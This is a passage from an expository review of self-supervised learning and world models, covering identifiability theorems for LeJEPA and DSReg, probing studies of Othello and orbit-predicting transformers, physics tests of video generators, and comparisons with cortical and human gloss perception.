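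They then froze the encoder and fitted a linear readout of depth. On indoor photographs, Pixio's readout put 90.8% of pixels within 25% of their true depth. The figure was 76.3% for DINOv3, a larger network that learns by matching representations, and 70.3% for the older masked autoencoder. On street scenes, Pixio scored 90.3% and DINOv3 73.2%. Becker and Hinton designed their agreement objective to find depth, but the linear readout recovered it more accurately from a network that learned by filling in pixels than from one that learned by matching representations.

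Yang and colleagues focused on depth, three-dimensional reconstruction and labelling each pixel, where fine detail matters, so their results do not show that pixels are the better target for recognising objects. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) still says that predicting in representation space produces more abstract features, but it also describes recent methods that add patch-level reconstruction to improve performance on tasks that need fine detail.

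### When the code must be a rotation of the causes

A linear readout can find depth even when no single latent variable tracks it, so these comparisons do not show how a network arranges its causes. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved what LeJEPA must learn in one kind of world. The world has d independent hidden causes, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, which change from one moment to the next as

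s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values of each cause. An unknown function g, which may be highly nonlinear, turns the causes into an input x = g(s), and the encoder turns the input into d latent variables z. LeJEPA minimises the alignment loss, the average squared distance between successive codes:

L = ⟨|z′ − z|²⟩

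The theorem assumes that training has succeeded in making the codes independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

L ≥ 2(1 − ρ)d

and equality holds only if z = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A network that reaches the minimum has therefore undone g completely, apart from the rotation.

The proof starts from the fact that each latent variable has variance 1, so bringing successive values closer together means increasing their correlation. Any function of Gaussian causes splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with no correlation between the parts. (The pieces are Hermite polynomials.) Over one step the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of variance in each part, then

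corr(z_j, z_j′) = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

and the two sides are equal only when the function is entirely linear. With two causes and ρ = 0.9, the smallest possible loss is 0.4. If a tenth of each latent variable's variance were quadratic, the correlation would fall from 0.9 to 0.891 and the loss would rise to 0.436. Once every latent variable is linear in the causes, the requirement that they be uncorrelated with variance 1 leaves only rotations and reflections.

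The Gaussian constraint alone is not enough to recover the causes. Two Gaussian causes remain Gaussian after a swirl, much like the one in Ghosh and colleagues' counterexample, that turns each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. But successive states usually lie at slightly different distances, so the swirl turns them by different angles and makes them less predictable from each other. Klindt and colleagues scrambled two causes with such a swirl, and LeJEPA recovered them up to a rotation.

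### Why only the Gaussian works

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Among worlds with independent causes, a stable distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian causes guarantee that the best code is linear. For a cause with density p(s) that diffuses at a constant rate, the most predictable function φ(s) satisfies

φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −λφ

where λ is a positive constant and the primes here mean derivatives with respect to s. If the most predictable function is the cause itself, then φ = s, φ′ = 1 and φ″ = 0. The equation becomes (log p)′ = −λs, and the only density that satisfies it is a Gaussian.

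For other distributions, the most predictable function is a nonlinear function of the cause. If a cause moves randomly between two limits and is equally likely to be anywhere between them, that function is a sine curve that flattens near the limits. It always increases with the cause, but a linear readout cannot recover the cause from it exactly.

When the causes are Gaussian, LeJEPA can rule out every nonlinear distortion, but not rotations. The theorem therefore guarantees linear identifiability, meaning that the representation recovers the causes up to a linear transformation, but not that each learned variable corresponds to one cause. This is consistent with independent component analysis, which cannot separate Gaussian causes because of the same rotations.

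With synthetic data that met the assumptions, a linear readout recovered the causes with an R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 causes. Klindt and colleagues then tried images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process, R² reached 0.95. When the angles came from a controller moving the arm towards goals, the best R² was about 0.8 for each joint, with pairs of images eight frames apart. With pairs two frames apart, R² was 0.73 for one joint and 0.01 for the other.

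Klindt and colleagues point out that these movements violated several assumptions. One was that all causes have the same ρ, and the proof suggests how violating it could matter. Across two frames, the slower joint's correlation with itself was 0.999 and the faster joint's was 0.996. For Gaussian causes, a quadratic function of the slower joint would have a correlation of 0.999², or 0.998, which is still higher than the faster joint's. Training could then favor a representation that describes the slower joint twice and omits the faster one. The Gaussian constraint should discourage this, but in practice training satisfies it only approximately.

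### The link to likelihood

A different proof does not require the causes themselves to be Gaussian. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, consider networks that also learn a predictor, which may be nonlinear. They show that such a network can recover the causes up to a linear map and a shift if the part of each new state that cannot be predicted from the past is Gaussian. The proof also requires an encoder that never gives two different real inputs the same code, and a predictor whose predictions cover the latent space.

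In a simulation with two causes and nonlinear motion, a network of this kind recovered the causes with an R² of 0.94. With V-JEPA's shortcut for avoiding collapse, Mikulasch and Zenke recovered them only approximately.

Their framework, latent distribution matching, also shows that the two camps are closer than they look. If q(z) is the probability that an assumed latent model gives to a code, and the encoder is invertible on the data, then

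⟨log q(x)⟩ = ⟨log q(z)⟩ + H(z) + constant

where H(z) is the entropy of the codes. The left side is the average log-probability of the inputs, the quantity that generative models maximise. On the right, the ⟨log q(z)⟩ term rewards codes that fit the model, and the entropy term prevents collapse. For pairs or sequences the same formula applies to all their codes together. A JEPA that follows this objective is therefore fitting the distribution of its inputs, even though it never produces an image.

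Mikulasch and Zenke suggest that these networks may discard little of their input. Their codes often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while natural images are estimated to vary in only a few tens of ways. On this view, predicting representations helps mainly by arranging information conveniently. But the size of a code shows only that it has room for the details, so a code with a thousand dimensions could still omit the flickering screen.

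### The cup and the knife

The rotation that LeJEPA leaves undetermined matters in practice. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent variable mixes the two positions, changing it changes both. The right rotation can't be determined from the distribution of the latent variables, so Zheng and colleagues look at how the input depends on those variables.

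A cause's dependency footprint is the set of observed variables it affects. Suppose the cup's position affects pixels 1 and 2, and the knife's position affects pixels 2 and 3, for a total of four dependences. If a rotation mixes both positions into each of the two latent variables, each latent variable affects all three pixels, for a total of six. Dependency-Sparsity Regularization (DSReg) searches for the rotation with the fewest dependences.

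Zheng and colleagues proved that this rotation gives one latent variable per cause, up to order and sign, if no two causes have the same footprint. One footprint may lie inside another, so a lamp that affects every pixel can be separated from a cup that affects a few. Earlier conditions for sparse nonlinear mixing did not allow this. If two causes affect exactly the same pixels, mixing them leaves the count unchanged, so the method can recover them only as a pair.

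The theorem also assumes that no fixed mixture of the causes' effects on a pixel cancels out in every state. The two sensors from earlier, x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂, violate both conditions. Each sensor depends on both causes, which makes four dependences. Rotating the causes so that the first variable is proportional to 2s₁ + s₂ leaves only three, because x₁ then depends on that variable alone. The other variable is proportional to x₂ − 0.8x₁, so these are the same false causes that Darmois's recipe produced. Cancellation is easy here because the effects are linear, which makes them the same in every state. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with distinct footprints, making about a tenth of each effect nonlinear was enough to bring the correlation with the true causes to 0.9.

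### How DSReg uses the input

DSReg has to estimate these dependences without knowing g. It freezes the encoder, rescales the codes so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1, and picks a number of inputs as anchors. For each anchor it finds the inputs with the most similar codes and fits a regression that predicts differences in the pixels from differences in the codes. The result is a matrix Bₐ of estimated effects near anchor a. With m anchors, DSReg then looks for the rotation R that minimises

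(1/m) Σₐ ‖BₐRᵀ‖₁

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute values of all entries. As in sparse coding, this sum favours a few large entries, and it is easier to minimise than an exact count.

Zheng and colleagues say that the method uses no reconstruction and no decoder, although they acknowledge that the regressions use the observations. The encoder is trained without either, but each regression is in effect a small linear decoder, fitted by squared error to predict the input's pixels.

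Reconstructing the input is still not the standard of success. The regression errors never change the encoder, and the search for a rotation does not reward accurate reconstruction. If the code ignored the flickering screen, the regressions would reconstruct the pixels poorly, but with enough examples to average out the flicker, they could still show which pixels the cup affects.

DSReg depends more on the form of the input than reconstruction does. Zheng and colleagues found that replacing the pixels with dense random mixtures of them destroys the footprints. Mixing the pixel values by a rotation would lose no information and leave squared reconstruction error unchanged. DSReg works on images because each pixel shows only a small part of the scene.

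The table shows three tests on rendered images, with the R² of a linear readout and the one-to-one correlation with the causes.

| Images | Causes | R², before and after | Correlation with LeJEPA alone | Correlation after DSReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes (one object in a coloured room) | 6 | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.921 |
| Coloured parts that vary in brightness | 8 | 0.918 | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Objects moving along separate lanes | 8 | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.961 |

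R² stays the same because a rotation neither adds nor removes information. In the last two tests, the correlations after DSReg nearly matched those of the best rotation that Zheng and colleagues could find using the true causes as labels. Principal component analysis and a standard ICA algorithm left the same latent variables almost as mixed as before. On dSprites, a set of simple moving shapes, the correlation after DSReg was only about 0.60. The encoder's R² was about 0.53 on that dataset, and a rotation can't recover information the encoder didn't capture.

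### What these proofs assume about the world

These results show that a learner can recover individual causes without training its encoder on pixel error, but not that it must give up reconstruction to do so. In both theorems the causes fully determine the image, so a code that satisfies the theorems tracks the causes and also keeps enough information to reproduce the input. A decoder could undo the rotation and then apply g to reproduce every pixel.

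The test images were also built to suit the method. Zheng and colleagues drew the causes from the Gaussian process that the LeJEPA theorem requires, and they have not yet tried DSReg on a physical robot. In the test with moving objects, each object had its own lane, and so its own footprint. On a real table, a cup and a knife could pass over the same pixels at different times. In the theorem, a footprint includes every pixel the cause ever affects, so the two footprints could be identical and the guarantee would no longer apply. The practical method might still separate the objects, because it estimates effects near one anchor at a time, and at any moment the two objects cover different pixels.

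The LeJEPA theorem also does not cover the flickering screen, which was the reason for avoiding reconstruction. Unpredictable flicker is a cause with ρ = 0, but the theorem applies only when every cause has the same positive ρ and the encoder has exactly one latent variable per cause. Klindt and colleagues tested encoders with fewer latent variables than causes, but the causes were all equally predictable. Each encoder recovered as many causes, or combinations of causes, as it had latent variables and lost the rest. They leave open what determines which ones an encoder keeps.

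## What networks trained to predict have learned about their sources

The theorems apply to worlds that meet their assumptions, and they do not show what an ordinary network learns from ordinary training. To study this, researchers train networks on a process they know completely, such as a board game or a planet's orbit, and test whether the networks' internal states track the hidden variables of that process.

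### The board behind the moves

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the design behind most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Its only task was to predict the next move, and it never received the board, the rules or even which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorized games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on one particular square, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the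 time.

The hidden variable is whether each square is black, white or empty. Li and colleagues looked for it with probes, which are small models trained to predict a known variable from a network's internal activity while the network stays fixed. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares when reading the trained network and 26.2% when reading an untrained copy. The untrained network is a needed comparison because the list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board by itself.

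Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity partway through a game, adjusting it until the probe's output for one square changed. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, while the original predictions would have averaged 2.68 against the same board. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses something like a board to work out the legal moves.

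Linear probes, which compute only weighted sums, at first had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network had learned the hidden variable, but it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether the disc is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so its colour depends on both that label and whose turn it is, just as the side of the cup depends on two facts in the network with a match variable. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", the error rate of linear probes fell below 10%. Othello's rules treat the two players alike, so predicting a legal move requires only knowing who owns each disc relative to the player whose turn it is.

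The finding has held up well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, and each predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

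A network may track a source only where doing so improves its predictions. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and games with altered rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The same list of moves can be legal in both games yet lead to different boards, but of 20 million random games of the variant, only about 19 would still be legal Othello after ten moves. On lists legal in both games, probes recovered the Othello board with 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%, although they read the variant's board well in its ordinary games. Such a list almost certainly comes from Othello, so losing track of the variant's board adds almost nothing to a network's prediction error.

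### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict planets' future positions had learned the hidden cause of their motion, gravity. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

Gravity pulls a planet towards its sun with a force

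F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been predicting orbits by way of this force, a little extra training should have been enough to make it output the force. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its forces at the other points were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its outputs. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, one of them F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

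A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no predictor could infer that mass from the path. This could make the test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces within each system for the first test, and for the second they supplied two true values from every system they tested on.

A better objection is that a network can predict these orbits without computing the force. The simulated planets do not pull on each other, so each one follows an ellipse, as Kepler described before Newton explained why. A network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and use it to predict later ones.

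Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that networks do this, but that they can learn the force under different conditions. They first identified a flaw in the original design by Vafa and colleagues, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started the network with an unrelated random code for each bin. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together, and the best linear readout of position from the learned codes had an R² of only 0.86. The force depends on distance, so a network that represents position this imprecisely is unlikely to compute it.

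Liu and colleagues then trained networks on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each one received. Linear probes gave opposite results at the two extremes:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A standard approximation to Newton's equation explains why two positions lead to the force. If xₜ is the planet's position at step t, m its mass and Δt the time between steps, then

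xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + (F/m)(Δt)²

Without any force on it, the planet would repeat its last movement. The force changes that movement, so a network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force to predict the next one. A network given 100 positions can instead fit the whole curve.

The networks with long histories also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between these networks by prediction error would therefore favor one that encodes ellipses over one that encodes forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that encoding the force would generalize better to unfamiliar situations. Their data were also simpler than Vafa's. Every sun pulled with the same strength, so two positions were enough. If the suns differed in mass, a network would need at least one more position to infer the strength of the pull.

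### Present, used and transferable

The Othello network and the orbit network both predicted almost perfectly, but only the Othello network appears to have learned the hidden variables. The results differ partly because the tests used different standards for what counts as tracking a source.

| Test | A network tracks a source if | Othello board | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | a probe can compute the source from the network's internal activity | Yes | Yes, given two past positions |
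| Intervention | changing the encoded source changes the output as a change in the real source would | Yes | Not tried in these studies |
| Transfer | the network easily learns new tasks that depend on the source | Mixed | No |

Decoding is the weakest test of what a network has learned, because it can recover variables that the network doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks trained on strings of nested brackets. Probes recovered how deeply a bracket was nested, how far apart brackets were in the nested structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the activity that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on the networks' performance, but blocking the connection that carried the next bracket to close destroyed their performance.

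A probe can also succeed by reading something merely correlated with its target, as word frequency is with part of speech (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Probes can also miss information that the network uses. In networks that count the objects in an image, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found internal states that revealed little about the count to a probe, although replacing them changed the answer. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the importance of what it reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments that removed what a probe had read and found that the damage to the network's performance did not necessarily match the probe's accuracy.

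Intervention comes closer to showing that a network uses a variable, but only for the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested networks on a new task. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled examples, and checked its answers on other lists of moves. A network that tracks the board should give the same answer for lists that lead to the same board, and often different answers for lists that lead to different boards. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not improve either score.

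The trained network was worse at telling two boards apart when both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that still allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The network seems to have learned as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

But other results in the same study suggest that the network did learn to represent the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to say which colour had more discs. The transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one trained from scratch. Learning to predict moves first also helped on tasks about the position of the discs, though by less. The random labels are an unusually severe test, because a network can encode the order of the moves as well as the board, and 100 labels may be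 too few for it to learn to use the board. I don't think the Othello network failed the transfer test, although it clearly doesn't rely on the board alone.

The force test is less severe, since the force is a simple function of the masses and positions. Vafa and colleagues also tried it on three 2025 language models. They gave each model an orbit of 450 points and the force at 10 of them, and the models' estimates for the other points were mostly poor. This is weak evidence about whether the models had learned mechanics, because the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

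### Changing one weight at a time

In the Othello and orbit experiments, researchers started with a known hidden variable and looked for it in a network. Kumar and colleagues had no known variables to look for in their two networks that draw the same skull, so they changed one connection weight at a time and observed how the picture changed. On this test, a network has captured the structure of the skull if changing one weight alters one meaningful feature and leaves the rest intact.

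In the network that visitors to Picbreeder bred, one weight controlled how far the skull's mouth opened and another made an eye wink. Most weight changes kept the face symmetric. In the network trained by gradient descent, every weight the researchers changed distorted the skull in a meaningless way, and the two halves of the face changed separately. This network had stored the two halves as unrelated patterns that happened to match.

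Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network might contain the same orderly features in a rotated form, as LeJEPA's codes can. They viewed the hidden activity along its principal components and changed many weights at once in random directions, and the disorder remained. This rules out the simplest version of the idea, but the features could still look orderly under some other change of variables.

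The evidence so far comes from only three pictures, and the bred networks had a very different history of selection, so the comparison doesn't isolate what made them orderly. *Learning the identity* (2026) supports the general point with simpler networks, in which the starting weights and the training process determine how the layers divide up a function. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that large language models may be similarly fragmented. Their example is GPT-3, a 2020 model that correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the fragmentation may remain even then.

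If how orderly a network is matters, the effect should show up when the network has to learn something new. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that orderly networks keep their old abilities better during new training.

### Keeping track over time

A network can encode a source correctly now and still be wrong about what will happen to it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, made this into a test. Let s be the true state of the world, a an action, and f(s, a) the state that follows. Let r(s) be the network's code for a state and f̂ its own prediction of the next code. They call the network faithful if different states always have different codes and

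f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

In words, predicting the next code must give the same result as letting the world move on and encoding what happens.

They applied the test to three well-known designs on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. DreamerV3 reconstructs its input, while LeWM, which is a JEPA, and TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards, do not. None was faithful. Probes usually recovered positions from the codes with at most 7% of the error a meaningless probe would make, but velocities were harder to recover, especially from networks trained on images. On the cart task, the image networks' predictions left the true path within 0.6 seconds of simulated time. In these experiments, neither reconstructing the input nor avoiding reconstruction was enough to make a network track the causes as they changed.

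Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, found a similar gap with a swinging pendulum. Without friction, a pendulum's energy stays constant. Bao trained DreamerV3 on videos of one and searched its internal states for a quantity that stayed constant during each video. In three trained networks, the quantity found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the true energy. An untrained network reached 0.908, so the high correlation is not decisive on its own. Bao's better evidence is that the search found nothing comparable in networks trained on a pendulum with friction, whose energy does not stay constant.

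When the trained networks predicted ahead without new images, their version of the energy drifted. Holding it constant reduced the error in the predicted images by 2.9% to 3.5%, whereas holding a random quantity constant usually made the error much larger. The gain was small, the study covered a single pendulum, and in one of the three networks some random corrections worked better. Still, the result suggests that the networks had learned a real regularity that their predictions didn't maintain. Christou, Kar and Xhelollari (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, likewise found that a better readout of a physical quantity doesn't necessarily improve long predictions.

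### Video generators

Nobody has a full list of the hidden causes behind ordinary video, and researchers often can't look inside commercial generators. They can still check whether the objects in a generated video move as real ones would. This is difficult because a video has no stated scale or playback speed. A ball that seems to fall too slowly might be large and far away, or the video might be in slow motion.

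Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoided this by comparing two objects in the same video. Two blocks of different mass that start together on identical slopes should reach the bottom together, whatever the scale or frame rate. If they take times t₁ and t₂, the video scores

S = 1 − |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂)

Block times of 2 and 3 seconds give a score of 0.8. A score of 0.42 would mean that one block took nearly four times as long as the other.

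Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested six generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, on eight kinds of motion, starting each video from a frame of a real experiment. No generator scored above 0.42 overall, although all scored around 0.8 on a standard measure of visual quality. Larger versions of the same generator did no better. The overall scores are, if anything, too high, because the researchers first removed videos in which the basic motion was wrong, such as a dropped object that did not fall.

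In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of physics, including optics, fluids, melting and magnetism. They made 1,280 videos with eight generators and measured quantities such as angles, periods and liquid levels. The best generator scored 57.76 out of 100. A video received no credit for its physics if objects vanished or changed identity, or if the software could not take the measurements, so some of the shortfall may not be due to wrong physics.

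These tests count a generator as tracking a cause if its videos obey the law that governs that cause. They don't measure what the generator encodes internally, so it could encode the motion correctly and still fail by losing it while drawing the frames. Conversely, a network can detect impossible events, as V-JEPA did in the surprise test, without being able to generate possible ones.

The generators' failures also count against them by the reconstruction standard. The two blocks arrive together in real videos, so they would also do so in generated videos that matched the real distribution. The generators scored high on visual quality despite matching that distribution poorly. The orbit network is stronger evidence against the hope that prediction will yield the causes, because its predictions were nearly perfect and it still had not learned the force.

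## Evidence from the cortex and from human perception

Nobody tells an infant how strongly a spoon reflects light, so the visual system, like these networks, has to discover gloss from images, over a lifetime or through evolution. To find out what kind of learning it uses, researchers train networks on different objectives and compare them with people's mistakes and recordings from neurons.

### Why bumpy surfaces look glossier

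Gloss is hard to judge because the highlights on a surface depend on its shape and the lighting as well as its material. In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) asked whether a network trained only to model images would separate these causes. They rendered 10,000 pictures of bumpy surfaces, half matte and half glossy, under six natural lighting environments. The bumps, their depth and the surface colour varied at random.

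Storrs and colleagues trained a PixelVAE, a variational autoencoder that generates an image one pixel at a time. It predicts each pixel from the pixels already generated and from a code of ten numbers that summarises the whole image. Training makes the training images more probable under the model, so the objective falls under the reconstruction standard. For comparison, they also trained a supervised network to label the same images as high or low gloss.

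The PixelVAE was trained without gloss labels, yet a linear readout of its code classified new surfaces as glossy or matte with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the supervised network. Its code also contained more information about the lighting and bump depth than the supervised network's did. No single number in the code did nearly as well as all ten together, so the network had recovered the causes as a group without giving each one its own variable.

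Twenty people then rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces. The PixelVAE predicted their ratings with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the surfaces' true reflectance and 0.40 for the supervised network. Because the PixelVAE predicted the ratings better than the true reflectance did, it must have shared some of the observers' errors.

Storrs and colleagues tested this with 20 sequences of seven images in which the bumps grew deeper and nothing else changed. People usually judged the bumpier surfaces glossier, but in seven sequences they saw the most gloss at a middle depth. The PixelVAE correctly predicted for 18 of the 20 sequences whether perceived gloss would rise steadily, and its median R² was 0.71. The supervised network's median was −1.45, far worse than predicting the average gloss for every image. These results probably exaggerate the usual gap between the networks, because the researchers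 chose sequences on which the two disagreed.

The result gives some support to both views. A network that learned only to model its input partly separated the causes, as defenders of reconstruction would hope, and it made errors where people do. But it was a good model of perception because of that separation. Pixel reconstruction alone was not enough, since a plain autoencoder with 4,096 latent variables predicted people's judgements less well than the true reflectance did.

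People stop seeing highlights as reflections when the highlights do not line up with the bumps beneath them, but shifting the highlights had no measurable effect on the PixelVAE's predicted gloss. Storrs and colleagues attribute this to the training images, which were still pictures from a single viewpoint and so carried little information about three-dimensional shape.

A newer study, co-authored by Storrs and Fleming, suggests a simpler explanation of the human errors. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) combined 36 shapes, 36 lighting environments and three viewpoints into 3,888 images. They asked 295 people online to adjust a reference object until its gloss matched that of the object shown. The average settings correlated at only 0.52 with the true reflectance, but a typical observer's settings correlated at 0.86 with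 those of others who judged the same images.

Morimoto and colleagues trained some networks on these settings and others on the true reflectance. A network with a single filter, 15 pixels wide, reached a correlation of 0.65 with people's judgements. The filter responds to a bright blob with diagonal ridges, and the network's output depends only on the filter's strongest response in the image. A much deeper network, trained on the true reflectance with extra images, reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the true reflectance but below 0.5 with people's judgements. The single filter also sorted 185 photographs of real materials into matte and glossy with 91.9% accuracy.

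People may therefore judge gloss largely by looking for highlights, without working out what the surface is made of. Shared errors are then weaker evidence of shared learning, because any system that relies on highlights is likely to make similar mistakes. The earlier explanation may still hold, because the single-filter network learned from people's answers and so cannot explain how people came to use such a feature without labels. People could have acquired it by learning to model images, and the PixelVAE's predicted gloss did fall when Storrs and colleagues made the highlights smaller, fainter or blurrier.

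### Face cells and single factors

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that each track a single cause, which judgements of gloss can't reveal. They used recordings of 159 neurons made while two macaques viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. The neurons lay in a face-selective patch of the inferotemporal cortex (IT), at the end of the ventral stream, the visual pathway for recognising objects.

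Higgins and colleagues compared the neurons with a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder that multiplies the KL penalty in the evidence lower bound by a number β. Setting β above 1 pushes the latent variables harder towards independence but makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

They predicted each neuron's firing from the latent variables and measured how much the prediction relied on a single variable, a score they call alignment. A neuron that follows only a variable for smiling would score high. If a rotation spread smiling over ten variables, the code would hold the same information but the score would fall. Most comparisons between networks and brains don't detect this difference, because they allow any weighted sum of a network's units.

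The β-VAE aligned with the neurons better than a plain autoencoder, an ordinary variational autoencoder, principal components, independent components, two classifiers and a handcrafted model of faces. Its alignment dropped sharply when Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons' responses with random weighted sums of them, so the match depended on the individual neurons. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment correlated at 0.96 with a measure of how well each network had separated its factors. With the β-VAE, the researchers could also reconstruct unfamiliar faces from the activity of 12 neurons, compared with 30 for the plain autoencoder and 27 for the ordinary variational autoencoder.

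This is unusually direct evidence that some cortical cells each encode something like a single variable. It is less clear whether those variables are causes. The photographs came with no record of their true causes, and 300 people supplied the labels by describing what changed when a latent variable changed. On average, 32.1% agreed on the most popular label, compared with 11.8% by chance. The faces were also frontal, centred and normally lit, so lighting and viewpoint, the most obvious hidden causes of an image, hardly varied.

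The β-VAE found only 11 factors and captured less of the neurons' overall activity than most competing models did. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, a study of the human face network, notes that its own separated factors did not seem to include fine details such as the size and position of the eyes. Earlier work had found that face patches in other primates encode such details.

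It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond faces. *Unsupervised models of the brain* (2021), a review on the neuroscience blog xcorr, explains the opposing view that a population of neurons can represent the same factors equally well in rotated form, with no neuron devoted to any one factor. Vafidis and Rangel treat mixed representations throughout the brain as well established in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (2025). The face result and the evidence for mixing could be compatible if the face patches are unusual, or if neurons look mixed because experimenters test them with the wrong variables.

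### Agreement against reconstruction

Networks trained with labels used to be the clear favourites as models of inferior temporal (IT) cortex. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) based its conclusion on a comparison of 37 models with IT in humans and monkeys. But training with labels was always an awkward account of development. According to xcorr, an infant would need a new label every five seconds, three hours a day, for more than a year to match the usual training set of a million images.

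In *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021) largely removed the need for labels in training models of the visual cortex. Their contrastive networks learned by matching altered versions of the same image, and they predicted neural responses in several areas of the ventral stream at least as well as the best supervised networks. The contrastive networks still produced brain-like representations when they learned only from video from cameras on children's heads.

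*A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* reports that the same contrastive networks also did better than both an autoencoder and a network trained to predict the next video frame. This result favours learning from agreement between views, which is how Becker and Hinton's depth modules learned. But the comparison predates stronger reconstruction networks such as Pixio, so it is mainly evidence against the reconstruction networks of its time.

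The contrastive objective also relies on its designers, who choose how to alter each image and therefore what the network should ignore. An animal gets different views of an object when the object or the animal's eyes move. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, came closer to this by training on artificial videos, made by gradually shifting and zooming across still photographs. Their objective rewards a network for keeping its output steady within a video and distinct between videos, much like Stone's rule for finding quantities that change slowly. They trained each of the network's three stages separately, with no error signal passing between them.

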